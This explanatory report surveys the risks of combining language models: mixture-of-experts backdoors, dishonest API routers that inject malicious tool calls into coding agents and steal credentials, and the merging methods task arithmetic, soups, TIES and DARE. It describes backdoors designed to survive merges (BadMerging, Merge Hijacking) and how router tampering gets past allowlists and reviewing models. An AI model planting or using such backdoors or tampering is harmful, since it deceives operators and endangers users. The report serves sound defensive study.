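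Owners take a risk too, because their weights may reveal some of their data. In a test on 10,000 mathematical documents, Shi and colleagues recovered close matches to 0.7% of them from the assembled model, compared with 0.1% from a model that had never seen them. They recommend that owners of sensitive data use differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one document.

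### Backdoors in mixture-of-experts models

Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in the open mixture-of-experts models Mixtral-8x7B, OLMoE-1B-7B and DeepSeek-MoE-16B. When the input contained the trigger, the models gave the attacker's chosen label when classifying sentiment, topic or emotion, wrote with the attacker's chosen slant, or refused to answer. The attack success rate was above 98% for most combinations of model and task. Performance on ordinary inputs stayed about the same.

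Seven general defences against backdoors left the attack's success rate above 80%. Removing the experts that the model seldom used for the affected task neutralised the backdoor but substantially reduced performance on unrelated tasks.

The contrast with FlexOlmo's news expert probably comes from how the experts were trained. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts, an expert that contributes little to one task may be important for another. FlexOlmo gives each data owner a separate expert. If this explanation is right, that separation lets an operator remove a suspected contributor's expert while affecting a narrower range of tasks.

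The attacker in these experiments had the complete model and could change parts that all the experts share. Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier attack, BadSwitch, which requires even more access because the attacker must control the routing while the model is in use. Someone who contributed a single expert to a network like FlexOlmo would have neither kind of control, but would supply a row of the gate, which Wang and colleagues left unchanged. The 98% figure is therefore a poor guide to what one contributor could achieve.

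### When the router itself is untrustworthy

Many developers reach language models through an API router, a service that forwards requests to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and returns the responses. People use these services to get many vendors' models through one account, to pay less, or to get access where the provider doesn't sell directly. Some API routers also choose which model answers, but often the customer names the model.

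The user's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider. The router can therefore read and alter everything the user and provider send each other. The risk is greatest for coding agents, which act on tool calls (instructions from the model to run a command or edit a file). An altered tool call can run malicious code on the developer's computer even though the model's response was sound.

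Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities in *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026). They ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment and planted credentials as bait. Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives the results for each group.

| Observed behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
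|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted cloud-computing credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

Nine of the 428 routers, or 2.1%, altered tool calls. That rate doesn't apply to API routers in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out services for large companies. It may also be too low for the sample itself, since other routers may tamper under conditions the tests didn't create.

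Routers with honest operators can also become dangerous. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy routers, and other people's traffic soon passed through them. That traffic contained about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent could run commands without asking the user. In March 2026, malicious versions of LiteLLM, the most widely used open-source router, appeared on a public software index and stole users' credentials.

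### Paying for one model and getting another

An API router can also replace the model the customer chose. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 services that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They asked questions that these models usually answer correctly and cheaper ones often miss, then compared the results with those from the official services.

Accuracy differed from the official results at seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few services, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers retested 35 combinations of service and model 11 to 18 days later, seven switched between suspicious and not suspicious.

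The largest gap was at a cheap service where the supposed Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of questions correctly, against 100% through the official service. If substitution were the only cause, another model must have handled at least 59% of the questions, and more if it got any right. But refusals counted as wrong answers, and changed instructions or settings could also lower the score. The test detects a difference in behaviour but can't identify the model that answered.

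Partial substitution is hard to detect. In simulations, Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model. Their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time, compared with 78% when they replaced half.

They found no confirmed malicious additions in 3,332 responses to simple coding and setup requests. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because the requests were short and harmless, and a router that tampers only in certain situations could have gone undetected. Four services returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests, and at one of these, account balances showed that customers paid for the extra tokens.

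### Safeguards against a dishonest router

The user's software can refuse commands that download from unapproved sites or install unapproved packages. Crosley reports that in Liu and colleagues' tests this rule blocked all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. An attacker who knew about the rule got past it every time. A second defence, which looked for unusual commands, caught 89% of simple alterations and about half of the more evasive ones, but also wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless commands.

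In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from a similar rule. They tested 400 malicious tool calls on three programming tasks, for 1,200 trials per condition. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the calls with their own safeguards. Some agents had built-in automatic review, but its requests went through the same dishonest router. The researchers didn't test the mode in which a person approves each command.

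| Added defence on Claude Code | Malicious calls blocked |
|---|---|
| List of approved sites and packages | 31–44% |
| Separate language model reviewing each call | 39–64% |

The ranges cover four kinds of tampering and, for the review, four different reviewing models. This list's results probably differ from the 100% in the earlier tests because the samples were different. Liu and colleagues used commands that fetched files or installed packages, which such a list checks. Fu and colleagues also included malicious file edits and faulty code, which may involve no outside site or package.

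The reviewing models contacted their providers directly, so the router couldn't alter their verdicts. They still missed at least a third of the malicious calls. Between 9% and 53% of the calls they blocked were harmless, depending on the reviewer and the kind of tampering.

Users would have had trouble noticing the tampering from their results. In tests with four underlying models, it lowered the agent's task completion rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

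Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their responses, with the signature covering the model's name and the content of each tool call. The user's software could then check both before running anything. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that did this. A signature can't protect passwords or other secrets in the user's request, because the router reads the request before the provider receives it.

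Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, propose AEGIS, a safeguard that works without the provider's help. The part of the router that handles readable text runs in an enclave, a protected area of the processor that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The user's software checks a cryptographic fingerprint of the enclave's code and sends a request only if the fingerprint matches a version that someone has inspected.

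The protected code is 851 lines long, short enough for a person or a coding agent to inspect. In a small test, researchers planted ten faults in it. One coding agent found eight and another found all ten. AEGIS added about six milliseconds to each request and blocked tampering and the theft of secrets.

The operator still chooses which approved provider account receives each request, and can still see the request's timing and length. AEGIS also depends on secure hardware. Both AEGIS and signed responses assume that the provider and its model are honest, so neither would detect a bad answer from the model itself.

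## Merging: combining models by adding up their weights

Merging combines every participant's weights into a single set, so a bad participant can no longer be kept away from a question, as it can be with a router. The harm therefore depends on how the merging method combines that participant's weights with the others.

### Why a common base matters

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a measure of its errors. Researchers picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of all the weights. Fine-tuning usually moves a model only a short distance, so models fine-tuned from the same base tend to stay in the same valley, and a point halfway between two of them lies in that valley too. Networks that started from different random weights usually end up in different valleys, with a ridge between them.

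Song and Zheng give a limit on the damage from averaging two models:

loss of the average ≤ average of the two losses + (C/8) × d²

Here d is the distance between the two sets of weights, and C measures how sharply the loss landscape can curve. Doubling the distance quadruples the possible extra loss, so models that have moved far from their common base are riskier to merge.

Unrelated models can also have their units in different orders. For example, a tiny network can remove the minus sign from a number using two units. The first multiplies the input by a weight of +1, and the second by a weight of −1. Each unit outputs its result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, so both 3 and −3 become 3. A second network does the same job with its units in the opposite order, so its weights are −1 and +1. Averaging these weights gives 0 and 0, so the merged network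 outputs 0 for every input, although both originals were always correct.

Even ten units can be arranged in 3.6 million orders without changing what the network calculates. Software can try to match up the units of two unrelated networks before averaging the networks' weights.

Models with different architectures don't have matching weights to add. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) tries to get around this by adding, instead of weights, descriptions of what fine-tuning changed, measured on a shared set of test inputs.

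### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced task vectors. With θ standing for all of a model's weights, a task vector is

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

If a weight is 1.50 in the base model and 1.53 in the fine-tuned copy, its entry in the task vector is 0.03. A merge adds a weighted sum of task vectors to the base:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

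With a single task vector and λ = 1, the result is the fine-tuned model. With n vectors and every λ equal to 1/n, it is the average of the n fine-tuned models.

The choice of λ affects how much a larger pool dilutes a bad participant's change. In a plain average of six models, each contributes a sixth of its change, and in an average of twelve, a twelfth. But people who add task vectors often use one fixed λ for all of them. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) recommends 0.4 when there is no validation data to tune it. At that setting, a bad participant contributes 40% of its change no matter how many honest participants join.

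Ilharco and colleagues tested addition on image models fine-tuned for eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs. Merging two models preserved 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and merging all eight preserved 91.2%. Task vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, which may explain why they interfered so little.

A task vector can carry harmful behaviour as well as a skill. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an old OpenAI language model, on toxic comments, the share of its outputs that were toxic rose from 4.8% to 57%. When they instead subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, the share fell to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

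They also tried adding strangers' task vectors to their own models. They found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, tried each one with four text classifiers, and kept whichever did best on validation data. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6, a small gain given the risk of using a stranger's model chosen only by its score.

### Plain averaging and greedy soup

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, gave the name "soup" to an average of several fine-tuned models. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup selects its ingredients in these steps:

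1. Rank the models by their accuracy on validation data, and start with the best one.
2. Average the next model with those already in the soup, and test the result on the same data.
3. Keep the new model if accuracy has not fallen. Otherwise leave it out.
4. Repeat until every model has had a turn.

Suppose the best model scores 80%. Averaging in the second raises the score to 81%, so it stays. Averaging in the third lowers the score to 79%, so the procedure removes it from the soup and tries the fourth.

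Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 copies of an image model with different training settings. They compared soups, which average the weights of several copies into one model, with an ensemble, which runs the models separately and averages their outputs. Some of the tests used images unlike those in training, such as sketches.

| Method | Standard test | Altered tests | Models to run |
|---|---|---|---|
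| Best single model | 80.4% | 47.8% | 1 |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% | 1 |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% | 1 |
| Ensemble | 81.2% | 50.8% | 72 |

The greedy soup came within 0.2 points of the ensemble and took a small fraction of the compute to run. The uniform soup did slightly worse than the best single model on the standard test because it included every model, even the poor ones that some training settings had produced.

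Greedy soup should therefore keep out most weak participants, but it checks only what its validation data measure. If the data contain only mathematics questions, it can admit a model that gives dangerous medical advice, or one with a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the data. Later candidates are also easier to admit. The tenth model added makes up only a tenth of the average, so even a fairly bad one may lower the score too little to distinguish from chance variation. Song and Zheng describe a stricter version that requires each new model to improve the score, which would exclude one that merely does no visible harm.

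### TIES: choosing a direction for each weight

Averaging dilutes useful changes along with harmful ones. Yadav and colleagues identified two causes of this. Many of the changes in a task vector are small and hardly matter to its own task, but they shrink other models' important changes in the average. Models also change the same weight in opposite directions, and their changes then cancel. TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", deals with both problems:

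1. In each task vector, keep the largest changes (typically the top 20% by size) and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes from all the models. The sign of the total becomes the chosen sign.
3. Average only the changes that have the chosen sign, ignoring zeros.
4. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the base model.

Suppose three models change one weight by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.9, and all three changes survive the trimming. (Real changes are much smaller.) A plain average would change the weight by only −0.07. TIES adds the changes, gets −0.2, and then averages only the changes that are also negative. Only −0.9 is, so the merged change before scaling is −0.9, which comes entirely from one model even though the other two raised the weight.

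Song and Zheng call the second step majority voting, which is misleading. The original paper and *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) both compare the total size of the positive changes with that of the negative changes. If each model had one vote, the positive sign would have won and the result would have been +0.35.

A small difference can reverse the outcome. If the two positive changes had been +0.5 and +0.45, their total of 0.95 would have exceeded the negative change's 0.9. TIES would then have discarded the negative change and moved the weight by +0.475.

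Adding honest models makes it harder for one model's large change to a weight to dominate, but only if the honest models' own changes to that weight remain after trimming. If each model keeps 20% of its changes, independently of the others, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of five honest models has a change left at a given weight. If a sixth model does, its change is the only one there, and TIES doesn't divide it by six as an average would.

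This helps when the lone change belongs to a useful speciality. On a set of language tasks, separately fine-tuned copies of Google's T5-large averaged 88.8. A plain average of their weights scored 59.6, adding their task vectors scored 73.3, and TIES scored 76.9. (The last two methods, unlike averaging, used validation data to set λ.)

### DARE: dropping changes at random

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that they could delete most of a fine-tuned model's changes without much affecting its abilities. Their method, DARE ("drop and rescale"), sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p. On average, a change δ keeps its original value:

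(1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) + p × 0 = δ

With p = 0.9, a change of −0.9 has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming −9. Errors that large would ruin a calculation with one weight, but each unit in a language model adds up the effects of thousands of weights, so most of the random errors cancel. As a rough guide, if 4,096 equal changes all push a unit's output in the same direction, dropping 90% of them and scaling up the rest typically alters their combined effect by about 5%, and dropping 99% alters it by about 16%. Units with more inputs would have smaller errors, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerate more deletion.

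DARE removes some of the changes in each task vector to reduce the number of weights where several models' changes conflict. An operator still needs a method such as averaging or TIES to combine the vectors. DARE does not distinguish harmful changes from useful ones, and its rescaling preserves the expected size of both.

DARE works only when the changes to a model's weights are small, a limit that matters to anyone merging unfamiliar models. Ordinary fine-tuning usually keeps the changes within 0.002, but after further training on large amounts of general text they can reach about 0.03, and DARE then fails.

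Later tests of TIES and DARE on modern language models have been less encouraging than the original ones. In *Souper-Model*, Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025) merged three 8-billion-weight models that specialise in calling software tools. The originals scored between 68% and 72% on a test of this, while the merges made with TIES, DARE or both scored 43% to 44%. The merges' MMLU-Pro score was about 8%, roughly what guessing would score, compared with about 34% for the originals, although they did as well as the originals on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Maiti and colleagues suggest that trimming or randomly deleting changes may destroy a few critical weights that tasks requiring precision depend on.

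### When one contribution outweighs the rest

Suppose six models change a weight by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 6.0. The sixth model raises the mean change from 0.2 to 1.17, but the median stays at 0.2. A change of ordinary size would have had little effect on the mean, since even 0.6 would have raised it only to 0.27.

Averaging dilutes a contribution of ordinary size but doesn't limit a large one. In a pool of six, each participant's change counts for a sixth, and a sixth of a very large number is still large. In a vote, a participant can't cast a bigger ballot. The median offers similar protection, since in this example it stays at 0.2 whatever the sixth model contributes.

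Merging by the median would remove most of what specialists contribute. If only one model in six has changed a weight, the median change is zero. The table compares the methods on three weights, assuming that λ is 1 in TIES and that trimming removes none of the changes shown.

| Changes to one weight | Mean | TIES | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4, +0.3, −0.9 | −0.07 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 6.0 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.2 |
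| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0 |

The change of 0.5 in the last row might be a medical specialist's knowledge or a harmful participant's tampering. We can't tell which from the numbers alone, so a method that keeps rare skills will also let in rare harms. Trimming doesn't help with the second row either. TIES trims each task vector separately, so a model whose changes are all ten times larger than everyone else's still keeps its top 20%.

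Honest models can dominate a merge by accident. Song and Zheng note that higher learning rates, larger datasets and longer training produce larger weight changes, which can overwhelm those from more cautious training. An operator could scale the task vectors to the same length before adding them. This would limit each participant's total influence, but a participant could still have a large effect on a few weights.

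Some methods that aim to balance models' contributions may not do so. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) merged models trained separately to be helpful, honest and harmless. It found that extreme weight changes did more damage as more models were merged, and proposed reweighting the models so that large changes wouldn't dominate. But its formula weights each model in proportion to the total size of its most extreme changes, so a model with unusually large changes would get more weight, which seems to be the opposite of what was intended. The method still beat other merging methods by 1% to 3% in the paper's tests, where no participant was malicious.

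These calculations can't be used to predict how much harm a merged model will do, because they measure changes in weights rather than behaviour. Halving a task vector, for example, may remove a skill completely or hardly affect it.

### Who merges models, and what they gain

Large developers use merging as a step in building their own models. Maiti and colleagues report that Meta (for Llama 3) and Cohere have averaged weights during fine-tuning. According to Song and Zheng, the developers of the Chinese model Kimi k1.5 used merging to transfer abilities from a version that reasons at length to one that answers more briefly. In these cases one company controls all the merged models, so a hostile contributor is less likely than in a merge of publicly downloaded models.

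Developers also merge a model with an earlier version of itself. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended base models with the versions later trained to follow instructions. For Google's Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion weights, the best blends beat the instruction-trained versions by more than 4 points on MMLU-Pro. Part of that gain only reversed a loss from instruction training, because the base models had scored about 2 points higher than the instruction-trained versions. The blends were also less overconfident, though they became more toxic as the base model's share increased.

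Other developers merge models to add a language. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) adds weights trained on a target language to models that can already follow instructions. Song and Zheng describe a related method that subtracts the weights of an English base model from those of its chat version and adds the difference to a model trained on another language. The resulting model can hold a conversation without further training.

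In federated learning, organisations such as hospitals train copies of a model on their private data and send only the weights to a server. The standard method averages the copies, counting each in proportion to the amount of data it was trained on. A participant that reports its own amount of data therefore has some control over how much its copy counts, just as a FlexOlmo contributor has some control over how often the gate selects its expert.

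Hobbyists mostly combine public models. Merging requires no training data, and Hu and colleagues note that MergeKit can do it without a graphics processor. People who can't afford to train a language model can therefore still produce a new one. Yu and colleagues used DARE to make a merged model that ranked first among models with 7 billion weights on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

The clearest advantage of merging models over keeping them separate is that it saves memory and computation. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so keeping four ready takes about 560 gigabytes. A merged model takes up only 140 gigabytes and answers each question once.

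Quality is less certain, as Maiti and colleagues' tests with four tool-calling models of that size show:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Best original | 78.6% |
| Weakest original | 54.5% |
| Plain average of all four | 68.3% |
| Plain average of selected models | 78.4% |
| Weighted average of selected models | 80.7% |

The four originals' scores average 67.2%, so plain averaging of their weights did little better than picking one of the models at random for each question. The weaker models in this pool kept the merged model's score close to that average. To select models, the researchers looked for categories of questions where performance in one was only weakly related to performance in the others, then took the best model in each. They tried many ways of weighting the models and kept the one with the highest benchmark score, so the 2-point gain over the best original may be smaller on new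 questions.

Gains are even smaller when people merge whatever public models are available. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four base models from the Llama and Qwen families and twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random sets of two to twelve versions and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks. Of the six methods they tried, only adding task vectors reliably beat both the base model and the best individual version, generally by less than 1%.

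TIES stayed close to the base model's performance in these tests, probably in part because the researchers kept only the top 10% of changes and then scaled them to a tenth of their size. The only method that reliably helped was adding whole task vectors at full strength, which does not dilute any individual model's contribution.

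## What one harmful contributor does to a merged model

Researchers merge harmful models with sound ones to find out how much of the harmful behaviour the merged model takes on. They mainly test whether it complies with dangerous requests it should refuse, and whether it has inherited a backdoor from one of its members.

### Safety lost without malice

Developers usually train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Many specialist models lack this safeguard, even though no one set out to make them unsafe. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) gives two reasons: some specialist models never had safety training, and others lost part of its effect during specialist training.

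Hammoud and colleagues gave an early warning about unsafe members in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024). They tried several popular merging methods and found that the merged models took on a member's poor safety along with its skills. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) cites their work as evidence that simply merging specialists into a safety-trained model makes it less safe.

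Some of the specialist models in Hammoud and colleagues' 2024 experiments were already unsafe before merging. *AlignMerge* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) misreads this work, crediting it with the stronger finding that models which are each safe alone can produce an unsafe merge. The difference matters to an operator because, if only unsafe models cause the problem, testing each one before the merge would prevent it.

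Hammoud and colleagues' remedy builds on merging methods that use sample questions to decide how much each model should contribute. They had a model write examples of dangerous requests with suitable refusals, and added these to the samples. They then searched for a mixture that keeps both the refusals and the skills. The remedy needs no real safety data, but as Roy and colleagues point out, its effectiveness depends on how many kinds of danger the invented examples cover.

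A base model is another participant without safety training. Hu and colleagues blended the instruction-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base versions, in proportions from 10% to 90%. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic writing, safety scores fell as the base model's share grew, then levelled off near the base model's own score, at about 43% to 60%. Some blends therefore amplified the harm, because they were about as unsafe as the base model alone even though part of their weights came from the safer version. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%, so blending changed how the models behaved without adding to their hazardous knowledge.

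Hu and colleagues argue that this adds no new risk, since anyone can already download the base model. That is a fair point about what a malicious user could obtain, but it doesn't help an operator who offers a blend to the public and expects it to behave like the safety-trained version. Hu and colleagues also claim that any such blend is at least as safe as the base model. This is plausible for these two models, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic, because behaviour need not change in step with the weights.

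Merges of sound models do much better. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five specialist models, all descended from safety-trained models, in all ten possible pairs. On AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, the merged models' average compliance rate was close to zero. This result is consistent with the earlier warning, since none of the five was a bad member. AdvBench is also an easy test, because its requests are so blunt that most safety-trained models refuse them. A merged model could lose some caution in borderline cases and still score near zero.

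### When merging weakens a backdoor

In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) propose merging models to remove backdoors. Most of their tests used BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, which they fine-tuned to sort texts into categories. They planted five backdoors, each with a different trigger and in a separate copy of the model. For example, a backdoored copy labelled film reviews containing its trigger as negative, whatever the reviews said.

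They then averaged the weights of all five backdoored copies and one clean copy. A clean model sometimes gives the planted label by mistake, so the table shows how often it does so for comparison. The excess is the merged model's rate minus the clean model's. The proportional share is a sixth of the difference between a backdoored copy's rate before merging and the clean model's rate. All figures are averages over the five backdoors.

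| Task | Backdoored copy alone | Clean copy | Merge of six | Excess (points) | Proportional share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95.0% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 4.7 | 12.8 |
| Offensive posts | 96.8% | 42.4% | 50.5% | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| News topics | 91.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 0.7 | 14.8 |
| Questions and answers | 98.9% | 15.4% | 26.5% | 11.1 | 13.9 |

The merge clearly diluted the backdoors for film reviews and news topics. On the other two tasks, the harm was close to the proportional share. Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed within about a point of the backdoored copies'.

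The merge worked well despite having five corrupted members out of six because each backdoor had its own trigger. For any one trigger, the other five members behaved like honest participants. When Arora and colleagues left out the clean copy, the average rate on film reviews was still only 25.5%. If all five contributors had planted the same backdoor, they would presumably have reinforced one another.

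In another test, Arora and colleagues merged a backdoored copy with clean models trained on other collections of reviews. The number of clean models greatly affected the harm. The last column shows the rate we would expect if the harm fell in exact inverse proportion to the number of models merged.

| Clean partners | Average attack success rate | Rate if proportional |
|---|---|---|
| One, same reviews | 51% | 57% |
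| One, other reviews | 56–87% | 57% |
| Two, other reviews | 31–49% | 44% |
| Three, other reviews | 26% | 38% |

With a single partner, the result depended heavily on the choice of partner. A partner trained on IMDB film reviews left two of the five backdoors almost intact, with success rates over 99%. With three partners, merging reduced the harm, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by only a point or two.

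The harm can shrink slowly at first and then quickly, because a backdoor works as long as its diluted effect exceeds the review's own preference for the right label. As a simplified example, suppose the trigger adds 3 to the score of the planted label, while the content of the review favours the right label by 1. Averaging with one clean model halves the trigger's effect to 1.5, which is still enough for the planted label to win. Averaging with three reduces it to 0.75, and the right label wins. Real reviews vary in how clearly they favour one label, so a backdoor's success rate falls gradually instead of all at once.

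The model also suggests that a stronger planted change would survive merging with more partners. Consistent with this, Arora and colleagues found that merging protected less when the backdoored copy had trained longer than the clean one. When the backdoored copy had trained for nine rounds and the clean copy for three, the merged model had an attack success rate of 67.3%, well above the other combinations.

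The merging method made little difference. Average rates on film reviews were 23.1% for plain averaging and 22.8% for TIES, which trims small changes and picks a direction for each weight. TIES can preserve a change that only one member makes, but that did not help the backdoors here, where every member had learned the same task. But when the clean members had learned from other reviews, TIES gave less protection than averaging.

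Merging also weakened backdoors in larger language models. With Llama-2-7B, the average attack success rate on film reviews was 17% after merging. Arora and colleagues then downloaded models from a backdoor detection competition that produced a fixed harmful text 98.5% of the time when the trigger was present. Averaging such a model with one clean model reduced the rate to 2%. In a similar test, merging cut a model's rate of wrong positive verdicts from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for the clean model.

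The merged model gave that protection but was less accurate than the clean one on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It scored 55.5%, compared with 61.8% for the clean model and 50.0% for the backdoored one. An operator who already has a good clean model for the job would do better to use it alone. Merging is more useful when every available model is suspect, or when the suspect one has a skill that the others lack. However, Arora and colleagues' method requires all the models to produce the same kind of output, which rules out many merges of models with different specialities.

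### Backdoors that survive merging

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who, unlike those behind the backdoors described above, expects the model to be merged. The experiments used image classifiers based on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. Existing backdoors worked well in a single classifier, but their success rates fell below 20% after merging. The new attack's success rate exceeded 90% with only one backdoored model in the merge.

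*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) follows this work in merging one backdoored classifier with five clean ones. With six models, the proportional share of a backdoor that always works is about 17 points. The older backdoors were near or below their proportional share, while the new one was far above it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a contributor can harm other contributors' tasks. In one example, the attacker supplies a model for recognising everyday objects, and another contributor supplies one for traffic signs. The merged model classifies a speed limit sign as a stop sign when the trigger is in the picture. An operator who checks a suspect model only on its own task would miss this.

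Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report the same spread from one task to another in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*. They merged two backdoored image classifiers with four clean ones. With the best existing merging method, the attack success rate was over 70% on the two backdoored tasks and averaged over 35% across all six. If those rates were exactly 70% and 35%, the four clean tasks would average about 17%. Some of that would be ordinary mistakes, but on at least one clean task the merged model's rate was higher than that of the task's own model before merging.

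For language models, the clearest evidence comes from *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They merged three versions of Llama-3-8B, which specialised in recognising paraphrases, matching questions with answers, and detecting hate speech. One carried a backdoor that made it answer any input containing the trigger with a fixed, irrelevant word. The table compares their attack with older ones for a merge that simply adds task vectors. They ran LoBAM, an earlier attack on image models, at two strengths.

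| Planted backdoor | Success before merging | Success after merging | Accuracy on ordinary inputs (paraphrases, questions, hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77.8%, 84.6%, 85.8% |
| BadNets, an ordinary backdoor | 100% | 0% | 68.2%, 84.0%, 85.8% |
| LoBAM, weaker | 100% | 0.4% | 54.6%, 80.0%, 83.0% |
| LoBAM, stronger | 100% | 100% | 50.6%, 71.8%, 60.8% |
| Merge Hijacking | 100% | 100% | 74.4%, 84.6%, 84.8% |

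The ordinary backdoor did not survive merging, as Arora and colleagues would predict. LoBAM, a stronger attack, survived but ruined the merged model's accuracy. Its contributed model also scored zero on paraphrases before merging, so a basic test would have exposed it. Merge Hijacking survived, and the merged model's ordinary scores stayed close to those of a clean merge. The largest difference, 3.4 points on paraphrases, is small enough to be chance on a test of 500 questions.

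Other merging methods gave little protection. With DARE, which randomly deletes some changes and scales up the rest, the attack still succeeded in about 94% of cases. The lowest rate for any of the four methods was 91.8%.

A larger pool did not help either. Yuan and colleagues merged between two and six models with one malicious member, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. If the harm were proportional to the malicious member's share of a six-model pool, the rate would be about 17%, so the merge amplified the harm sixfold, the maximum possible. Reducing the malicious member's weight lowered the rate only when the weight was small. A weight of 0.2, well below an equal one-third share, was enough for a high success rate. At low weights the member's own skill disappeared too, so an operator who gave every member such a low weight would gain little from merging.

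The attack also worked when Yuan and colleagues merged the malicious model with two public mathematics models, and when two of the merged models carried different backdoors. They also tested another attack, BadMerging, which had a success rate above 90% in merges of image classifiers. On Llama-3-8B it failed completely, even before merging, so findings about image models may not apply to text models.

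Pawlak and colleagues tested merges of image classifiers that had all learned the same task, because a backdoor is harder to preserve in such merges. They merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, giving each model a tenth of the weight. They report that a strengthened attack survived even then.

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Every study that tried ordinary backdoors found that merging weakened them, often to almost nothing. Researchers had designed most of the surviving backdoors specifically for merging. The exception is Yang and colleagues' experiment, where two of the six members carried a common backdoor for image models. Merging weakened it, but it still succeeded more than 70% of the time on the backdoored tasks. A model that its owner corrupted by accident, perhaps by using poisoned data, is therefore likely to do less harm in a merge with several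 other members than it would alone. Merging does not offer the same protection against a hostile contributor who expects it, and anyone who uploads a model to a public hub knows that others may merge it.

### Why operators must test the merged model

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) found that a contributor that passes safety tests on its own can still make the merged model unsafe. The operator must therefore test the merged model as well as each member. The test should cover every member's speciality, because a backdoor can spread to tasks outside its contributor's speciality. If the operator later adds a member, changes the weights or switches to another merging method, the result is a new model that needs its own test.

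Such a test can detect a general loss of safety, since the operator can send the merged model harmful requests. It will usually miss a backdoor, because the operator doesn't know the trigger.

### Keeping a merge safe

The easiest way to protect against a loss of safety is to merge a specialist model with the model it was fine-tuned from. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that combining a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning restored much of its safety while improving its performance on the new task. This requires no additional safety data, but the earlier model must be safe.

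Operators can also add safety to a model the way they add a skill. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors* describes MergeAlign, which adds a vector for safety training to specialist models in medicine and finance. The merged models were about as safe as the general instruction-trained model and lost little of their specialist ability. To get the vector, the operator needs a safety-trained model related to the specialist. Song and Zheng warn that the same arithmetic can remove a model's safety training. They also note that subtracting unwanted behaviour too strongly often makes a model less fluent, while subtracting it too weakly may leave some of the behaviour in place.

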